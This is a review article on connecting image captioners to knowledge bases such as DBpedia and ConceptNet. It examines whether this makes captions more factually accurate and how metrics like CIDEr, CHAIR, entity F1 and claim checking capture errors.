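# Knowledge bases in image captioning: methods and the evidence on factual accuracy

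## Captions, knowledge bases and the kinds of factual error

Image captioning is the automatic writing of descriptions for pictures. A captioner is a model that takes an image, sometimes with other input such as a news article or the photographer's coordinates, and writes a sentence or two about it. Captions help blind and partially sighted people understand images on the web, and hospitals are interested in using them to draft reports on scans.

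Captioners describe common things well, such as a bus, a horse or a man with a bat. They are much worse at facts the image doesn't show, such as a bridge's name, who designed it and when. Since about 2016, researchers have tried to fill this gap by connecting captioners to a knowledge base, a store of facts that people can look up and edit, kept outside the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). It is not obvious that this makes captions more accurate.

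### How a captioner writes a sentence

Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014), in *Show and Tell*, borrowed the basic design from machine translation. An image encoder turns the pixels into a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. In their case, the encoder was a neural network already trained to classify pictures. A decoder then turns the vector into words, one at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, based on the image and the words so far. The chosen word becomes input to the next step. Special start and stop words mark the beginning and end of the sequence.

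For an image I and a caption S made of the words S₀ to S_N, the probability of the whole caption is the product of the probabilities of its words, or in logarithms:

log p(S | I) = Σₜ log p(Sₜ | I, S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁)

Training adjusts the weights to make this sum as large as possible for captions that people wrote. To caption a new picture, Vinyals and colleagues kept the 20 most probable partial sentences at every step and took the best complete one, a procedure called beam search.

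One vector is a cramped summary of a busy photograph. Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, kept a separate vector aᵢ for each region of the picture and had the decoder weight the regions afresh before every word. A small network f scores each region against the decoder's current state h, giving eₜᵢ = f(aᵢ, hₜ₋₁). A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

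αₜᵢ = exp(eₜᵢ) / Σₖ exp(eₜₖ)

The decoder then receives the weighted average Σᵢ αₜᵢaᵢ, a mechanism called attention. If the next word is "bridge", the regions showing the bridge should carry most of the weight.

Most recent captioners use transformers, networks built almost entirely from attention, and are pretrained on very large collections of web images and text. *Evolution of Image Captioning Models* (Saouabe, Tizra and Banoui, 2026) traces the development of captioners from fill-in-the-blank templates onward. Attention also lets a decoder weight facts as well as image regions, provided the facts are included in its input.

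The training formula rewards a caption for being what an annotator would probably have written. It doesn't measure truth, and probable words are sometimes wrong. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) describe a captioner that wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a picture with no fork. They compared the mistake with the predictions of two simpler models. The model given only the picture predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the model given only the preceding words predicted fork, spoon and bowl. The captioner therefore most likely added the fork because such sentences usually end that way.

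### Why the sentence comes out generic

What annotators write depends on their instructions. For the dataset that most captioning research uses, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, asked crowd workers to describe pictures found by searching Flickr for pairs of everyday objects from a list of 80 categories. The instructions included "Do not give people proper names" and also ruled out describing things that might have happened in the past, so a caption would rarely give the date of a building. No rule forbade naming places, but pictures chosen because they show things like dogs and dining tables rarely call for a place name, and workers would seldom know the name of an unfamiliar bridge.

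Larger datasets came from the web, where names are common, and their builders removed the names on purpose. Sharma, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Conceptual Captions*, collected pictures with their alt-text, the description a web page attaches to an image. Their software replaced names with general words and deleted dates. *Large-scale representation learning from visually grounded untranscribed speech* (2019) reproduces an example whose alt-text named Justin Timberlake, a festival, a day in September 2017 and Franklin, Tennessee. The software reduced this to "pop artist performs at the festival in a city".

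Names were reasonably left out because, as Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021) explain in *Conceptual 12M*, they make captions extremely difficult to learn. Zhao, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Informative Image Captioning with External Sources of Information*, add that captioners had produced hallucinations and misidentifications when they had to recognise names from pixels alone while also writing the sentence. Writing "city" instead of a name avoids naming the wrong city. However, leaving names out also left few examples of some of them in the training data. "Chevrolet" occurs once in the 3.3 million captions of the cleaned dataset and 12,181 times in the 12.4 million of its successor, for which Changpinyo and colleagues kept all names except those of people.

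Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Generic*, measured the effect on captioners. They collected 1,424 pictures of landmarks, brands, dishes and film characters and counted how many captions contained a correct keyword such as "Eiffel Tower" or "sushi". Three conventional captioners trained on COCO scored between 2.8% and 4.6%. A much larger pretrained model, OFA, scored 43.8%, but only 34.0% after further training on COCO, which made it less likely to use names it had already learned. *Beam-Guided Knowledge Replay for Knowledge-Rich Image Captioning using Vision-Language Model* (2025) reports the same kind of loss. However, another model, GIT, rose from 34.6% to 55.6% after the same training. Cheng and colleagues believe its original captions were too short to show what it had learned.

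Training on captions that contain names can teach a captioner to include names without getting them right. *Generating image captions with external encyclopedic knowledge* (Nikiforova, Deoskar and colleagues, 2022) trained a plain captioner as a baseline on data from Geograph, a British website where volunteers post photographs of places with informative captions. The captioner learned the style of these captions, including names and dates, so it would name the bridge in a photograph of one, but none of its facts were correct.

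### Triples, ontologies and entity linking

Most knowledge bases that researchers attach to captioners are knowledge graphs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Graphs Meet Multi-Modal Learning*, define a knowledge graph as sets of entities, relations and statements. An entity here is a particular named person, place, organisation, work or product. Each statement is a triple that either relates two entities, as in (Theatre Royal, architect, John Nash), or gives an entity a value, as in (Theatre Royal, built in, 1720).

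An ontology is the formal scheme behind the triples. It lists the classes of thing that may occur, usually in a hierarchy (a theatre is a building, a building is a structure), together with the permitted relations and their constraints. Software can use an ontology to reject malformed triples, but it is much less useful for catching ordinary factual mistakes. If the ontology requires an architect to be a person, for example, software can reject (Kelso Bridge, architect, River Tweed) but not (Kelso Bridge, architect, John Nash), which is well formed but false.

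Four stores come up again and again in captioning research:

- DBpedia is a knowledge graph that software extracts from Wikipedia, largely from the fact boxes beside the articles.
- Wikidata is a knowledge graph that volunteers edit directly, under the same foundation as Wikipedia.
- ConceptNet holds common-sense relations between ordinary concepts, so that "beach" leads to "coast", "driftwood" and "ocean".
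- Wikipedia itself is running text, richer than triples and harder to search for a single fact.

A knowledge base is useful only if the right entry can be found. Entity linking is the task of deciding which entry a name, or a region of an image, refers to. Linking names can be fairly mechanical. Zhao and colleagues sent theirs to Google's Knowledge Graph and used the entries that matched. But names are ambiguous. Britain has many Theatres Royal, and a lookup on the name alone cannot distinguish the one in London's Haymarket from the one in Bath. Images are harder to link because a photograph of a stone bridge, for example, contains no text to look up unless there is a sign in it.

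A model can also store knowledge in its weights. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Multimodal Learning* (Lymperaiou and Stamou, 2022) calls this implicit knowledge, as opposed to knowledge from an external source. Nobody can correct an implicit fact, such as a date, by editing it directly in the weights. OFA relied on implicit knowledge for its 43.8%.

### Four faults in one photograph

One of the test pictures used by Nikiforova and colleagues shows Kelso Bridge, in the Scottish Borders. The photographer's caption names the bridge, places it below the meeting of the Tweed and the Teviot, credits John Rennie, and dates its construction to between 1800 and 1803. Several captioners described the same photograph, and together they made most of the possible kinds of error.

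For a picture of Kelso Bridge, a standard captioner trained on COCO produced "A river with a bridge and a train on it." The bridge carries a road, so the train is almost certainly not in the picture. Rohrbach and colleagues studied this kind of error, in which a caption mentions an object that is not there, and found it in 7.4% to 17.7% of captions for COCO's usual test pictures, depending on the model. A checker needs only the picture to catch it.

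The captioner trained on Geograph without outside knowledge wrote "farndon bridge was opened in 1339 by monks", and another version, with ConceptNet terms as extra input, wrote "chertsey bridge dates from 1785". Both captions correctly describe a bridge but name the wrong one. The date in the second is about right for Chertsey Bridge, which is on the Thames, at the other end of Britain from the bridge in the photograph. Someone who checked that caption against an encyclopaedia without looking at the photograph would accept it.

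Suppose a caption reads "Kelso Bridge, designed by John Nash". It identifies the bridge correctly but names the wrong designer, and a reader can't detect the error from the picture, which doesn't show that Rennie designed the bridge. A milder case is the best of the machine captions, from a version that received DBpedia facts, which described the bridge as "built in 1800". Nikiforova and colleagues count that as correct, although according to the photographer, work only began that year and finished in 1803.

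Without the train, the first caption would read "a river with a bridge", which is true but leaves out the bridge's name and everything that depends on it. This is an omission rather than an error, because it doesn't lead the reader to believe anything false. Captions are summaries, as Rohrbach and colleagues point out, and nobody expects a summary to mention everything. Still, the caption may be nearly useless to a reader who wanted to know which bridge it was.

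False content is usually called hallucination, but researchers define the term differently. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) separates objects that are wrong or definitely absent, given the image, from objects whose presence the image cannot confirm, and counts both as hallucination. This definition works for everyday objects such as forks, but if it were extended to encyclopaedic facts, "designed by John Rennie" would count as hallucination even when true, because no photograph can confirm it. For captions that draw on outside knowledge, it makes more sense to accept a statement if either the image or the facts about its subject support it.

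### Identify, select, write

Any method that adds outside knowledge to a caption must identify the subject, select facts about it that suit the picture, and write them into a sentence without distorting them. These steps may happen in separate modules or inside one network.

When identification fails, the caption can name the wrong subject and add false details about it. If the system wrongly identifies a bridge as Chertsey Bridge, the facts it retrieves are false of the photograph, even though they are accurate for Chertsey Bridge and the decoder may copy them perfectly. A better database does not prevent this error, and a larger one may supply more false detail. A cautious system can leave the subject unnamed when identification is uncertain, so that the caption lacks a name instead of giving a wrong one.

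A captioning system can find the right entry and still select the wrong fact from it. DBpedia's facts about the Theatre Royal include a construction date of 1720 and a rebuilding in 1879. If a system uses the 1720 date to caption a photograph of the present front, the caption is wrong about the building pictured, even though the date is true of the theatre. The knowledge base may also be wrong or out of date, or it may have no suitable fact, in which case the decoder may produce a general description or a made-up detail. Nikiforova and colleagues concede that their captioner is unlikely to get its facts right when the database has nothing relevant.

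Writing fails when the decoder has the right facts in its input and still departs from them. It may add a train to a caption about a bridge because the two often appear together in its training captions. It may also wrongly combine facts. The triples about the Theatre Royal give 1720 and John Nash, and a fluent decoder could easily produce "built in 1720 by John Nash". That sentence would be false even though each triple is true, because Nash was born in 1752. Lymperaiou and Stamou describe how knowledge can be added early, together with the image and text, or late, to correct the model's output, but neither approach guarantees that the final sentence will match the knowledge base.

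Errors also compound across the steps. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three succeed only about 73% of the time. Readers cannot tell from a wrong date in a finished caption which step produced it, so a method can fix one step thoroughly and still leave most of the false statements in place.

Whether a knowledge base reduces factual errors also depends on which captioners are compared. Suppose one captioner describes each of a hundred photographs of bridges as "a bridge over a river" and makes no false statements. Another names every bridge and gets 80 right, so its captions are far more informative but include 20 false names. A better knowledge base that raised the number right to 90 would halve the errors, but there would still be ten more than from the captioner that named nothing. Which captioner is preferable depends on the reader. Rohrbach and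 colleagues cite a film-description contest whose judges cared more about correctness than specificity, and a study in which visually impaired people differed on whether they wanted coverage or correctness.

A paper can therefore honestly report a large gain from outside knowledge without showing that captions have become more truthful. Does outside knowledge reduce the number of false statements in captions, or does it only add specific statements, some true and some false?

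## How factual errors in captions are measured

Captioning papers mostly rely on automatic scores, which measure how closely a machine's caption matches a reference, a caption that a person wrote for the same picture. A high score means that the two captions share features such as words, objects or names. This is some evidence that the machine's caption is true, but how much depends on which score is used.

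Take a photograph with the reference caption "St Mary's Lighthouse, completed in 1898", and suppose that three captioners describe it:

- Generic caption: "a lighthouse by the sea"
- False-date caption: "St Mary's Lighthouse, completed in 1848"
- Island caption: "St Mary's Lighthouse on St Mary's Island"

The lighthouse is on St Mary's Island, in north-east England, so only the caption with the false date contains a factual error. A good measure of factual error should give that caption the worst score of the three.

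### CIDEr: overlap with human wording

Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, set out to measure how closely a caption matches the way most people describe the same picture. Their software reduces words to their stems, so that "fishing" becomes "fish", and splits each sentence into n-grams, which are runs of one to four consecutive words. Every n-gram k in a sentence s then gets a weight:

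gₖ(s) = (k's share of the n-grams in s) × log(number of images / number of images with k in a reference)

The logarithm is close to zero for phrases that turn up everywhere and large for rare ones, such as the name of a lighthouse. For each length n, the weights of a sentence form a vector gⁿ. The score is the cosine between the vector of the caption c and that of a reference sⱼ, averaged over all m references:

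CIDErₙ(c) = (1/m) Σⱼ gⁿ(c)·gⁿ(sⱼ) / (‖gⁿ(c)‖ ‖gⁿ(sⱼ)‖)

The cosine is 1 when two sentences contain the same n-grams in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. CIDEr is the average of the scores for the four n-gram lengths.

The lighthouse has only one reference caption. If every n-gram is given the same rarity weight for simplicity, the generic caption scores 0.05, the island caption 0.33 and the false-date caption 0.76. The false-date caption scores highest because it repeats every word of the reference except the year. The island caption scores lower because the reference's writer happened to mention a date and not the island. Realistic rarity weights would change these scores, but CIDEr would still count a false year and a true addition alike, as words that don't match the reference.

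A captioner can therefore raise its CIDEr score by learning the usual wording of reference captions. If many captions of buildings contain "completed in" and a year, a captioner that writes "completed in" and guesses the year will match n-grams in the references for many images. Nikiforova and colleagues' plain captioner learned to do this from Geograph.

Vedantam and colleagues said that CIDEr measures how similar a caption is to human captions, which they distinguished from how much people like it. The human judgements they used to validate CIDEr also had little to do with truth, because annotators chose which of two sentences was more similar to a third without seeing the picture. For COCO's public evaluation server, Chen and colleagues adopted a variant, CIDEr-D, which limits the credit for repeated words and penalises captions of unusual length. These changes make the score harder to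 game, but it still doesn't measure factual accuracy.

Rohrbach and colleagues give a real example in which one captioner wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" about a picture with no bench and got a CIDEr score of 0.87. Another mentioned the woman and the phone but no bench, and got 0.54. They also compared five captioners with and without training that directly rewards CIDEr. All five scored higher on CIDEr with this training, but the share of captions that mentioned an absent object rose in three, stayed the same in one and fell slightly in one. TopDown had the largest rise, from 8.4% to 13.6%, while its CIDEr score went from 107.6 to 117.2 (papers usually multiply the score by 100).

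### CHAIR: objects that aren't there

Rohrbach and colleagues had a replacement in mind for this kind of error, or at least a companion to CIDEr. CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, comes in two versions:

CHAIRᵢ = mentions of absent objects / all mentions of objects

CHAIRₛ = captions that mention an absent object / all captions

A lower CHAIR score means a lower rate of hallucinated objects. The software looks only for the 80 kinds of object that COCO's annotators outlined in its pictures. A list of synonyms maps other words onto them, so that "player" counts as a person, and a special rule keeps "hot dog" from counting as a dog. An object counts as present if the annotators outlined it or any of the reference captions mentions it. CHAIR needs both sources because annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables,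 and caption writers leave out much of what they see. When Rohrbach and colleagues used either source alone, the hallucination rates came out too high.

Lighthouses are not among the 80 objects, nor are islands or dates. All three lighthouse captions therefore pass CHAIR without a fault.

CHAIR also does not penalize omissions. A captioner that wrote "a nice view" under every picture would get a perfect CHAIRₛ of zero. If each object a captioner mentions has an independent 5% chance of being absent from the image, a caption with two objects will contain an error about 10% of the time and a caption with ten objects about 40% of the time, although the captioner is equally reliable in both cases. CHAIRᵢ accounts for the number of mentions, but a captioner can still improve its score by mentioning only the most obvious objects.

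Rohrbach and colleagues found no obvious link between average length and hallucination in the short captions they studied in 2018. Current tests use much longer captions. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports CHAIR on 500 random COCO pictures, with captions of up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses the same limit and prompts for a detailed description. A CHAIRₛ score from such a test is not comparable with one for nine-word captions. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) also reports object recall, the share of the objects in the picture that the caption mentions. This is a sensible precaution, because a captioner that lowers its CHAIR score by saying less should also have lower recall.

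CHAIR alone can make an uninformative captioner look truthful. In *Knowledge-Enhanced Image Captioning with Adaptive Graph-based Multimodal Alignment and LLM*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared captioners on UniKnowCap, their test set of pictures that call for specialist or cultural knowledge. CapDec, a small captioner trained only on caption text, included a correct knowledge keyword in only 7.9% of its captions, compared with 32.1% to 46.8% for the other five baselines. Yet CapDec had the lowest CHAIRₛ of the six, at 8.2, while the others scored 9.3 to 11.2. Li and colleagues' own system scored lower still, at 7.3, while including far more keywords than CapDec.

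CHAIR scores on these pictures are also hard to interpret because the article's main text doesn't specify which objects the software looked for. COCO's 80 object categories would be a poor choice, since they include no drums, guitars or churches. In Li and colleagues' opening example, a man plays the timpani. Captions from two baselines place him in a church, one of these also calls the timpani steel drums, and a caption from a third baseline gives him a guitar. The original CHAIR, which uses COCO's categories, would miss all of these mistakes.

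A new object list would help, and *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) confirms that the calculation has to change for each dataset. But scores from different lists are not comparable. If nobody has outlined the objects in the new pictures, the software must rely on the reference captions to determine what is present. It then counts any real object a caption mentions as a hallucination if the references omit it, which penalizes captioners that mention more objects the most. This could account for some of CapDec's advantage.

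### Matching names

For names, researchers use precision and recall. *Transform and Tell* (2020), on captions for news photographs, relies on spaCy, a language-processing program that marks the named entities in a text. These include people, places, organisations and, in spaCy's scheme, dates. An entity in the machine caption counts as correct if exactly the same string of characters is an entity in the reference:

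entity precision P = correct entities / all entities in the machine caption

entity recall R = correct entities / all entities in the reference

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The lighthouse reference contains two entities, the name and 1898. The false-date caption has the right name and the wrong date, so its precision and recall are both one half. The island caption contains the name and St Mary's Island, and only the name matches the reference, so its precision, recall and F1 are the same as the false-date caption's. Entity precision measures agreement with one person's choice of what to mention, rather than truth. A low value can mean that a captioner produces invented names or correct entities that the reference omits. The generic caption contains no entities, so its recall is zero and its precision is undefined.

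The Entity Fidelity Score is a recent variant for news video. Miranda Paredes, Saavedra and Pizarro (2026), in *A Benchmarking Methodology to Assess Open-Source Video Large Language Models*, found that the usual scores hardly distinguished eight video captioners. They replaced exact matching with fuzzy matching, which counts two names as the same if their similarity reaches 85 out of 100, so "Boric" can match "Gabriel Boric". The score is the F1 of the resulting precision and recall for each clip, excluding clips whose reference has no names.

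The score separated the captioners on 9,838 BBC clips, ranging from 0.022 to 0.314. The best captioner, Google's Gemma 3, had a precision of 0.280 and a recall of 0.446. For a clip about a man trying to complete 90 challenges before turning 90, Gemma 3's caption included his name, Malcolm Metcalf, while the weakest captioner's described "two pilots in the cockpit". No captioner scored above 0.059 on clips from a Chilean television station, mainly because the station's keyword-like descriptions contain few names to match. Miranda Paredes and colleagues accept that the score means little for these clips.

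Their list of entity types covers people, places, organisations and events, but not dates. The lighthouse caption with the false date therefore scores a perfect 1, because the year isn't checked and the only remaining entity is correct. The island caption scores lower, at 0.67, because the reference doesn't mention the island.

Correct details that are missing from the reference description also lower a caption's score in the news clips. One BBC description says that migrants tried to cross the Channel a day after twelve people died. Gemma 3's caption placed the scene at Wimereux, in France, a detail that Miranda Paredes and colleagues praise as accurate. Yet their formula lowers precision for any place the BBC's description doesn't mention, whether correct or invented.

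Recognition accuracy, the keyword count that Cheng and colleagues used, is simpler:

recognition accuracy = captions with a valid keyword / all captions

If the keyword is "St Mary's Lighthouse", the false-date and island captions both pass and the generic caption fails. A caption that named a different lighthouse would also fail, which is a serious limitation when measuring false statements. CapDec's 7.9% means that 92.1% of its captions lacked a correct keyword, but the figure doesn't show how many of these were only vague and how many named the wrong thing. A captioner whose recognition accuracy rises is giving more correct names, but it may also be giving more incorrect ones.

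### Checking one claim at a time

The most direct approach is to split a caption into separate claims and find out whether each is true. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DetailVerifyBench*, describe an automatic version called FaithScore, which breaks a model's answer into small facts and verifies them one by one. The result is a kind of precision:

claim precision = supported claims / all claims

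Claim precision scores the island caption above the one with the false date. The false-date caption scores one half, because "This is St Mary's Lighthouse" is true but "it was completed in 1848" is false. The island caption scores 1 because both its claims are true. The generic caption also scores 1, because claim precision, like CHAIR, does not penalize omissions. It therefore makes sense to report the number of true claims as well.

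The table compares these measures on the four faults in the Kelso Bridge captions: an object that isn't in the image, the wrong name, a false fact about the right subject, and an omission. Medical captioning has its own measures, which are based on clinical findings.

| Measure | Absent object | Wrong name | False fact | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | Only as mismatched words | Only as mismatched words | Only as mismatched words | Only as missing words |
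| CHAIR | Yes, if the object is on the list | No | No | No |
| Entity precision | No | Yes | Only if the false part is a name or date | No |
| Entity recall | No | Yes, as a missing name | Only if the reference has the true name or date | Yes, for entities in the reference |
| Recognition accuracy | No | Yes, but it looks like an omission | No | Yes, but it looks like a wrong name |
| Claim checking | Yes | Yes, if the checker knows the subject | Yes, if the checker has a source | No |

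The conditions in the last row matter a great deal because a checker who has only the photograph needs a separate category for facts that the image can't confirm, like the one for objects in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*. Without that category, the checker must either pass every date or fail every date.

### When the answer key is the source

Checking names and dates in a caption requires evidence from outside the picture, and the most convenient source is often the database that supplied the captioner's facts. Nikiforova and colleagues, for example, built a captioner that draws on DBpedia and measured its factual accuracy by checking the captions against the same database.

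A checker that uses the same database as the captioner cannot detect the database's mistakes. Suppose the database wrongly gives 1848 for the lighthouse. The captioner copies 1848 into its caption, and the checker finds the same date in the database and marks the caption correct. The captioner that copies most faithfully therefore gets the best score, whether or not the facts are true. The date of 1800 for Kelso Bridge may be a mild example.

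Mistaken identity can slip through as well, as with the Chertsey Bridge caption, unless the checker knows from somewhere else what the photograph shows.

Checking captions against DBpedia also biases comparisons in favor of captioners that use it. A captioner without access to DBpedia may write something true that DBpedia doesn't contain, and it gets no credit for this. This rarely happens to a captioner that takes its facts from DBpedia.

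Checking captions against the database used to write them is useful because it tests the writing step, but it measures only agreement with the database. To find out whether the captions are true, someone has to compare at least a sample of them with an independent source, such as an archive or the photographer's own notes. Photographers make mistakes too, but their mistakes are unlikely to match the errors in the database.

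### Can software replace human checkers?

People can check claims carefully, but it takes time and money. Wang and colleagues paid an annotation company 12 yuan for each long caption that proved accurate and 17 yuan for each one with errors, to encourage thorough work. At those rates, checking 1,000 captions costs roughly 15,000 yuan, which is affordable for one test set but not for every experiment. Most researchers therefore want a score that predicts what human checkers would find.

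The older scores predict even general human opinion poorly. Rohrbach and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate captions from five captioners for 500 pictures, on a scale from 1 to 5. CIDEr's correlation with the ratings was 0.28, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Adding CHAIRₛ to CIDEr raised the correlation slightly, to 0.32. However, the workers were rating how much they liked each caption, which depends only partly on whether the caption is true.

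Many researchers now use a multimodal language model (a large language model that also accepts images) to judge captions. Li and colleagues had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, rate captions for 500 UniKnowCap pictures from 1 to 10, with attention to errors in objects, colours, locations and relations. CapDec scored lowest, at 6.73, while the other baselines scored between 6.92 and 8.32. CapDec also had the best CHAIR score among the baselines, so the two measures disagree about it even though both concern errors about what is in the picture. Determining which measure is more accurate would require human ratings of the same captions.

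DetailVerifyBench tests models as checkers more directly, by comparing them with people. Wang and colleagues took 1,000 pictures, split equally among software screens, nature, charts, films and posters. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote a caption for each, averaging around 200 words. Annotators then corrected the factual mistakes and changed as little else as possible, so that comparing the two versions showed exactly which words were wrong. About 63% of the captions contained at least one error. The rate was 26% for nature pictures and 90% for posters.

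More than ten models were then given the pictures and the original captions and asked to mark the wrong words. Wang and colleagues scored them by F1, computed over words instead of names. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B scored highest at 0.13, with a precision of 0.15 and a recall of 0.16, so most of the words it marked were correct and it missed most of the errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.12 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.07. Models were better at spotting misread text than misplaced objects.

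The same models did far better on errors that Wang and colleagues planted. One model inserted mistakes into the corrected captions, and Wang and colleagues removed any that another model could find from the wording alone, to leave only those that required looking at the picture. Even so, the best F1 on planted errors was 0.66, and GPT-5.4 rose from 0.07 on real errors to 0.45. The models ranked much the same in both tests, so planted errors are a reasonable way to compare checkers, but a bad way to estimate how many real errors a checker will catch.

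These scores probably understate how useful a model can be as a judge. Marking the exact words is harder than deciding whether a given claim is true, and newer models may do better at both. DetailVerifyBench's annotators also looked only for visual mistakes, such as wrong colours, counts and positions, so the benchmark doesn't test for errors like a false completion date, which a model might recognise from memory or look up.

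## Concept databases and ontologies, from 2016

The first captioners with outside knowledge relied on general databases of ordinary things. A detector found common objects, such as a surfboard. Software then looked up their labels in a database like ConceptNet, which links "surfboard" to "wave" and "surfer", and passed the related terms to the decoder. Researchers hoped this would let captions describe both the detected objects and what the scene is about. For a crowd around an empty volleyball court, for example, a good caption might say that people have gathered to watch a match.

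### DBpedia for questions, not captions

*Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering Based on Attributes and External Knowledge* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2016) describes a captioner and a question-answering system, but only the question-answering system used a database.

Their captioner uses as attributes the 256 most common words in the training captions, leaving out words like "a" and "of". A neural network estimates the probability that each attribute applies to the picture, and the decoder receives these 256 probabilities instead of the usual image vector. On COCO this gave a CIDEr score of 94 (multiplied by 100, like all CIDEr scores below), compared with 73 for a similar captioner that received image features. With the correct attributes, taken from human captions, the score was 107. Because the attributes came from the training captions, the gain did not come from outside knowledge.

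The system uses DBpedia when it answers questions. It takes the five most probable attributes, fetches DBpedia's short description of each and condenses the combined text into a vector. The answering network receives this vector together with the question, the attributes and a summary of the generated captions. In one example, the picture shows people with umbrellas on a beach, and the question is why they have them. The retrieved text includes a statement that large umbrellas often provide shade on sunny beaches, and the system answers "Shade".

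Wu and colleagues tested this on questions people wrote about COCO pictures. Adding DBpedia text to the attributes raised accuracy on "why" questions from 7.77% to 11.88%, and overall accuracy from 51.60% to 53.79%. On questions beginning "is there", accuracy fell from 87.10% to 85.87%. This makes sense because an encyclopaedia can explain why people take umbrellas to the beach but can't show whether a particular picture contains one. DBpedia made less difference when the system also had the generated captions. Overall accuracy then rose from 55.04% to 55.96%, and accuracy on "is there" questions rose very slightly. Most captions are statements about what is in the picture, so these results give little reason to expect the same text to make captions more accurate.

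### ConceptNet terms before the first word

In 2019, Zhou, Sun and Honavar, in *Improving Image Captioning by Leveraging Knowledge Graphs*, did connect a database to a captioner. Their system works as follows:

1. A detector that recognises more than 9,000 kinds of object lists those it finds with at least 30% confidence.
2. Software looks up each object in ConceptNet to get directly related terms. It then looks up all the objects together to get indirectly related terms, which should suit the scene as a whole. For a picture with hand luggage and a backpack, these included "traveller" and "day tripper".
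3. Two small networks turn the lists into vectors, d for the objects with their direct terms and i for the indirect terms. The system joins these end to end with the image vector a, and the decoder receives the result before it writes its first word: x₋₁ = a ‖ d ‖ i.

The decoder therefore receives the terms only once and can't look back at them as it writes. Zhou and colleagues trained versions with different inputs and compared them on COCO:

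| Input to the decoder | CIDEr-D |
|---|---|
| Image | 99.5 |
| Image and indirect terms | 100.5 |
| Image, detected objects and direct terms | 103.2 |
| Image, detected objects, direct and indirect terms | 103.6 |
| The same, with further training of the image encoder | 107.2 |

The full system scores 7.7 points above the image-only version, but 3.6 of those points came from training the image encoder further, which doesn't involve ConceptNet. Most of the remaining gain came from the detected objects and their direct terms, which were never tested separately. The object labels come from the picture, so the captioner may have improved mainly because it had a second, very broad detector. The indirect terms certainly came from ConceptNet, and they raised the score by 1.0 point when added to the image alone and by 0.4 when added to all the other inputs.

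In one example picture of cows, the detector found two breeds of cattle, ConceptNet supplied "dairy farm" and "feed lot", and one of the system's three captions placed the cows "in a barn". Versions without the indirect terms put them in a pen, a field, the dirt or the grass. Zhou and colleagues say the barn is correct. But ConceptNet would supply much the same terms for these breeds if the cows were standing in a meadow, and there is no count of how often such additions were right.

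### Raising the odds of related words

Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Boost Image Captioning with Knowledge Reasoning*, applied ConceptNet at every word instead. Their software takes the three objects detected with the highest scores and retrieves a list of related terms, each with a relevance p. Before the decoder chooses the next word w, the software adjusts its score:

new score(w) = old score(w) + λ·p(w), if w is on the list

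Words that aren't on the list keep their old scores, and a softmax turns all the scores into probabilities. Huang and colleagues set λ to 0.2, the value at which two measures of word overlap peaked. Since p is a probability, the adjustment adds at most 0.2 to a word's score, which multiplies its odds against any unlisted word by at most e^0.2, or about 1.22. This can change which of two words ranks higher when their scores are close, but it doesn't much help a word to which the decoder gives a very low probability.

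The list for a tennis picture included "court", which appeared in the caption, but also "badminton" and "pickleball", which would have been wrong. Relevance depends only on the detected labels, so the decoder must use the image to select which of the favoured words apply.

On COCO, ConceptNet raised CIDEr-D from 113.2 to 117.8. It added about as much, from 116.5 to 121.2, to a version that also gave more weight to informative words during training. These gains are larger than the one from the indirect terms in the 2019 system, but they still measure overlap with human wording. All four versions were also trained to maximise CIDEr directly, which Rohrbach and colleagues found can increase object hallucination. Huang and colleagues report no measure of hallucination, so it isn't clear whether the words ConceptNet favoured were true more often. In their opening example, outside knowledge suggests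 that a woman standing with her luggage "might be waiting for the bus", but a caption that stated this as fact would be a guess.

*Learning to Collocate Visual-Linguistic Neural Modules for Image Captioning* (2022) describes a later captioner that can consult ConceptNet selectively. Its decoder uses attention to weight stored ConceptNet entries according to what it has extracted from the picture. The motivating example is a wet road with people holding umbrellas, from which a person would infer rain even without visible raindrops. That inference has much better support than the bus, because both the wet road and the umbrellas suggest rain.

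### Naming objects missing from the training captions

Databases have a more direct use when a captioner lacks the right word. In novel object captioning, researchers remove from the training data every caption that mentions certain objects, then test the captioner on pictures of those objects. *Guided Open Vocabulary Image Captioning with Constrained Beam Search* (2016) describes a decoder that must include given words in its caption. When those words were the correct labels for the pictures, the share of captions that people judged at least as good as human ones rose from 11% to 22%.

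The usual small test withholds eight kinds of object from COCO, including zebras, pizzas and suitcases. The score is F1 for the object's name, averaged over the eight. F1 penalises both missing and false mentions, so it is better than CIDEr for testing whether the captioner has named the object correctly.

Mogadala, Bista and colleagues (2018), in *Knowledge Guided Attention and Inference for Describing Images Containing Unseen Objects*, used DBpedia for this task. They linked words in COCO captions to DBpedia entries and trained a classifier to predict the entries from images. The decoder attends to vectors encoding the entries' relations in the graph. To produce a word missing from its training captions, it copies the weights of the most similar word in them, so "zebra" gets the weights of "giraffe". The software replaces the known word with the new one only if the classifier ranks the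 new one among its top five entries.

The average F1 was 55.0, slightly below the 55.6 of the best earlier system, which used no knowledge graph. Mogadala and colleagues also tested their captioner on 634 kinds of object from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Their best version used 90.8% of the new names in at least one caption, but only 34.2% of its captions named the pictured object correctly, compared with 31.1% for the earlier system.

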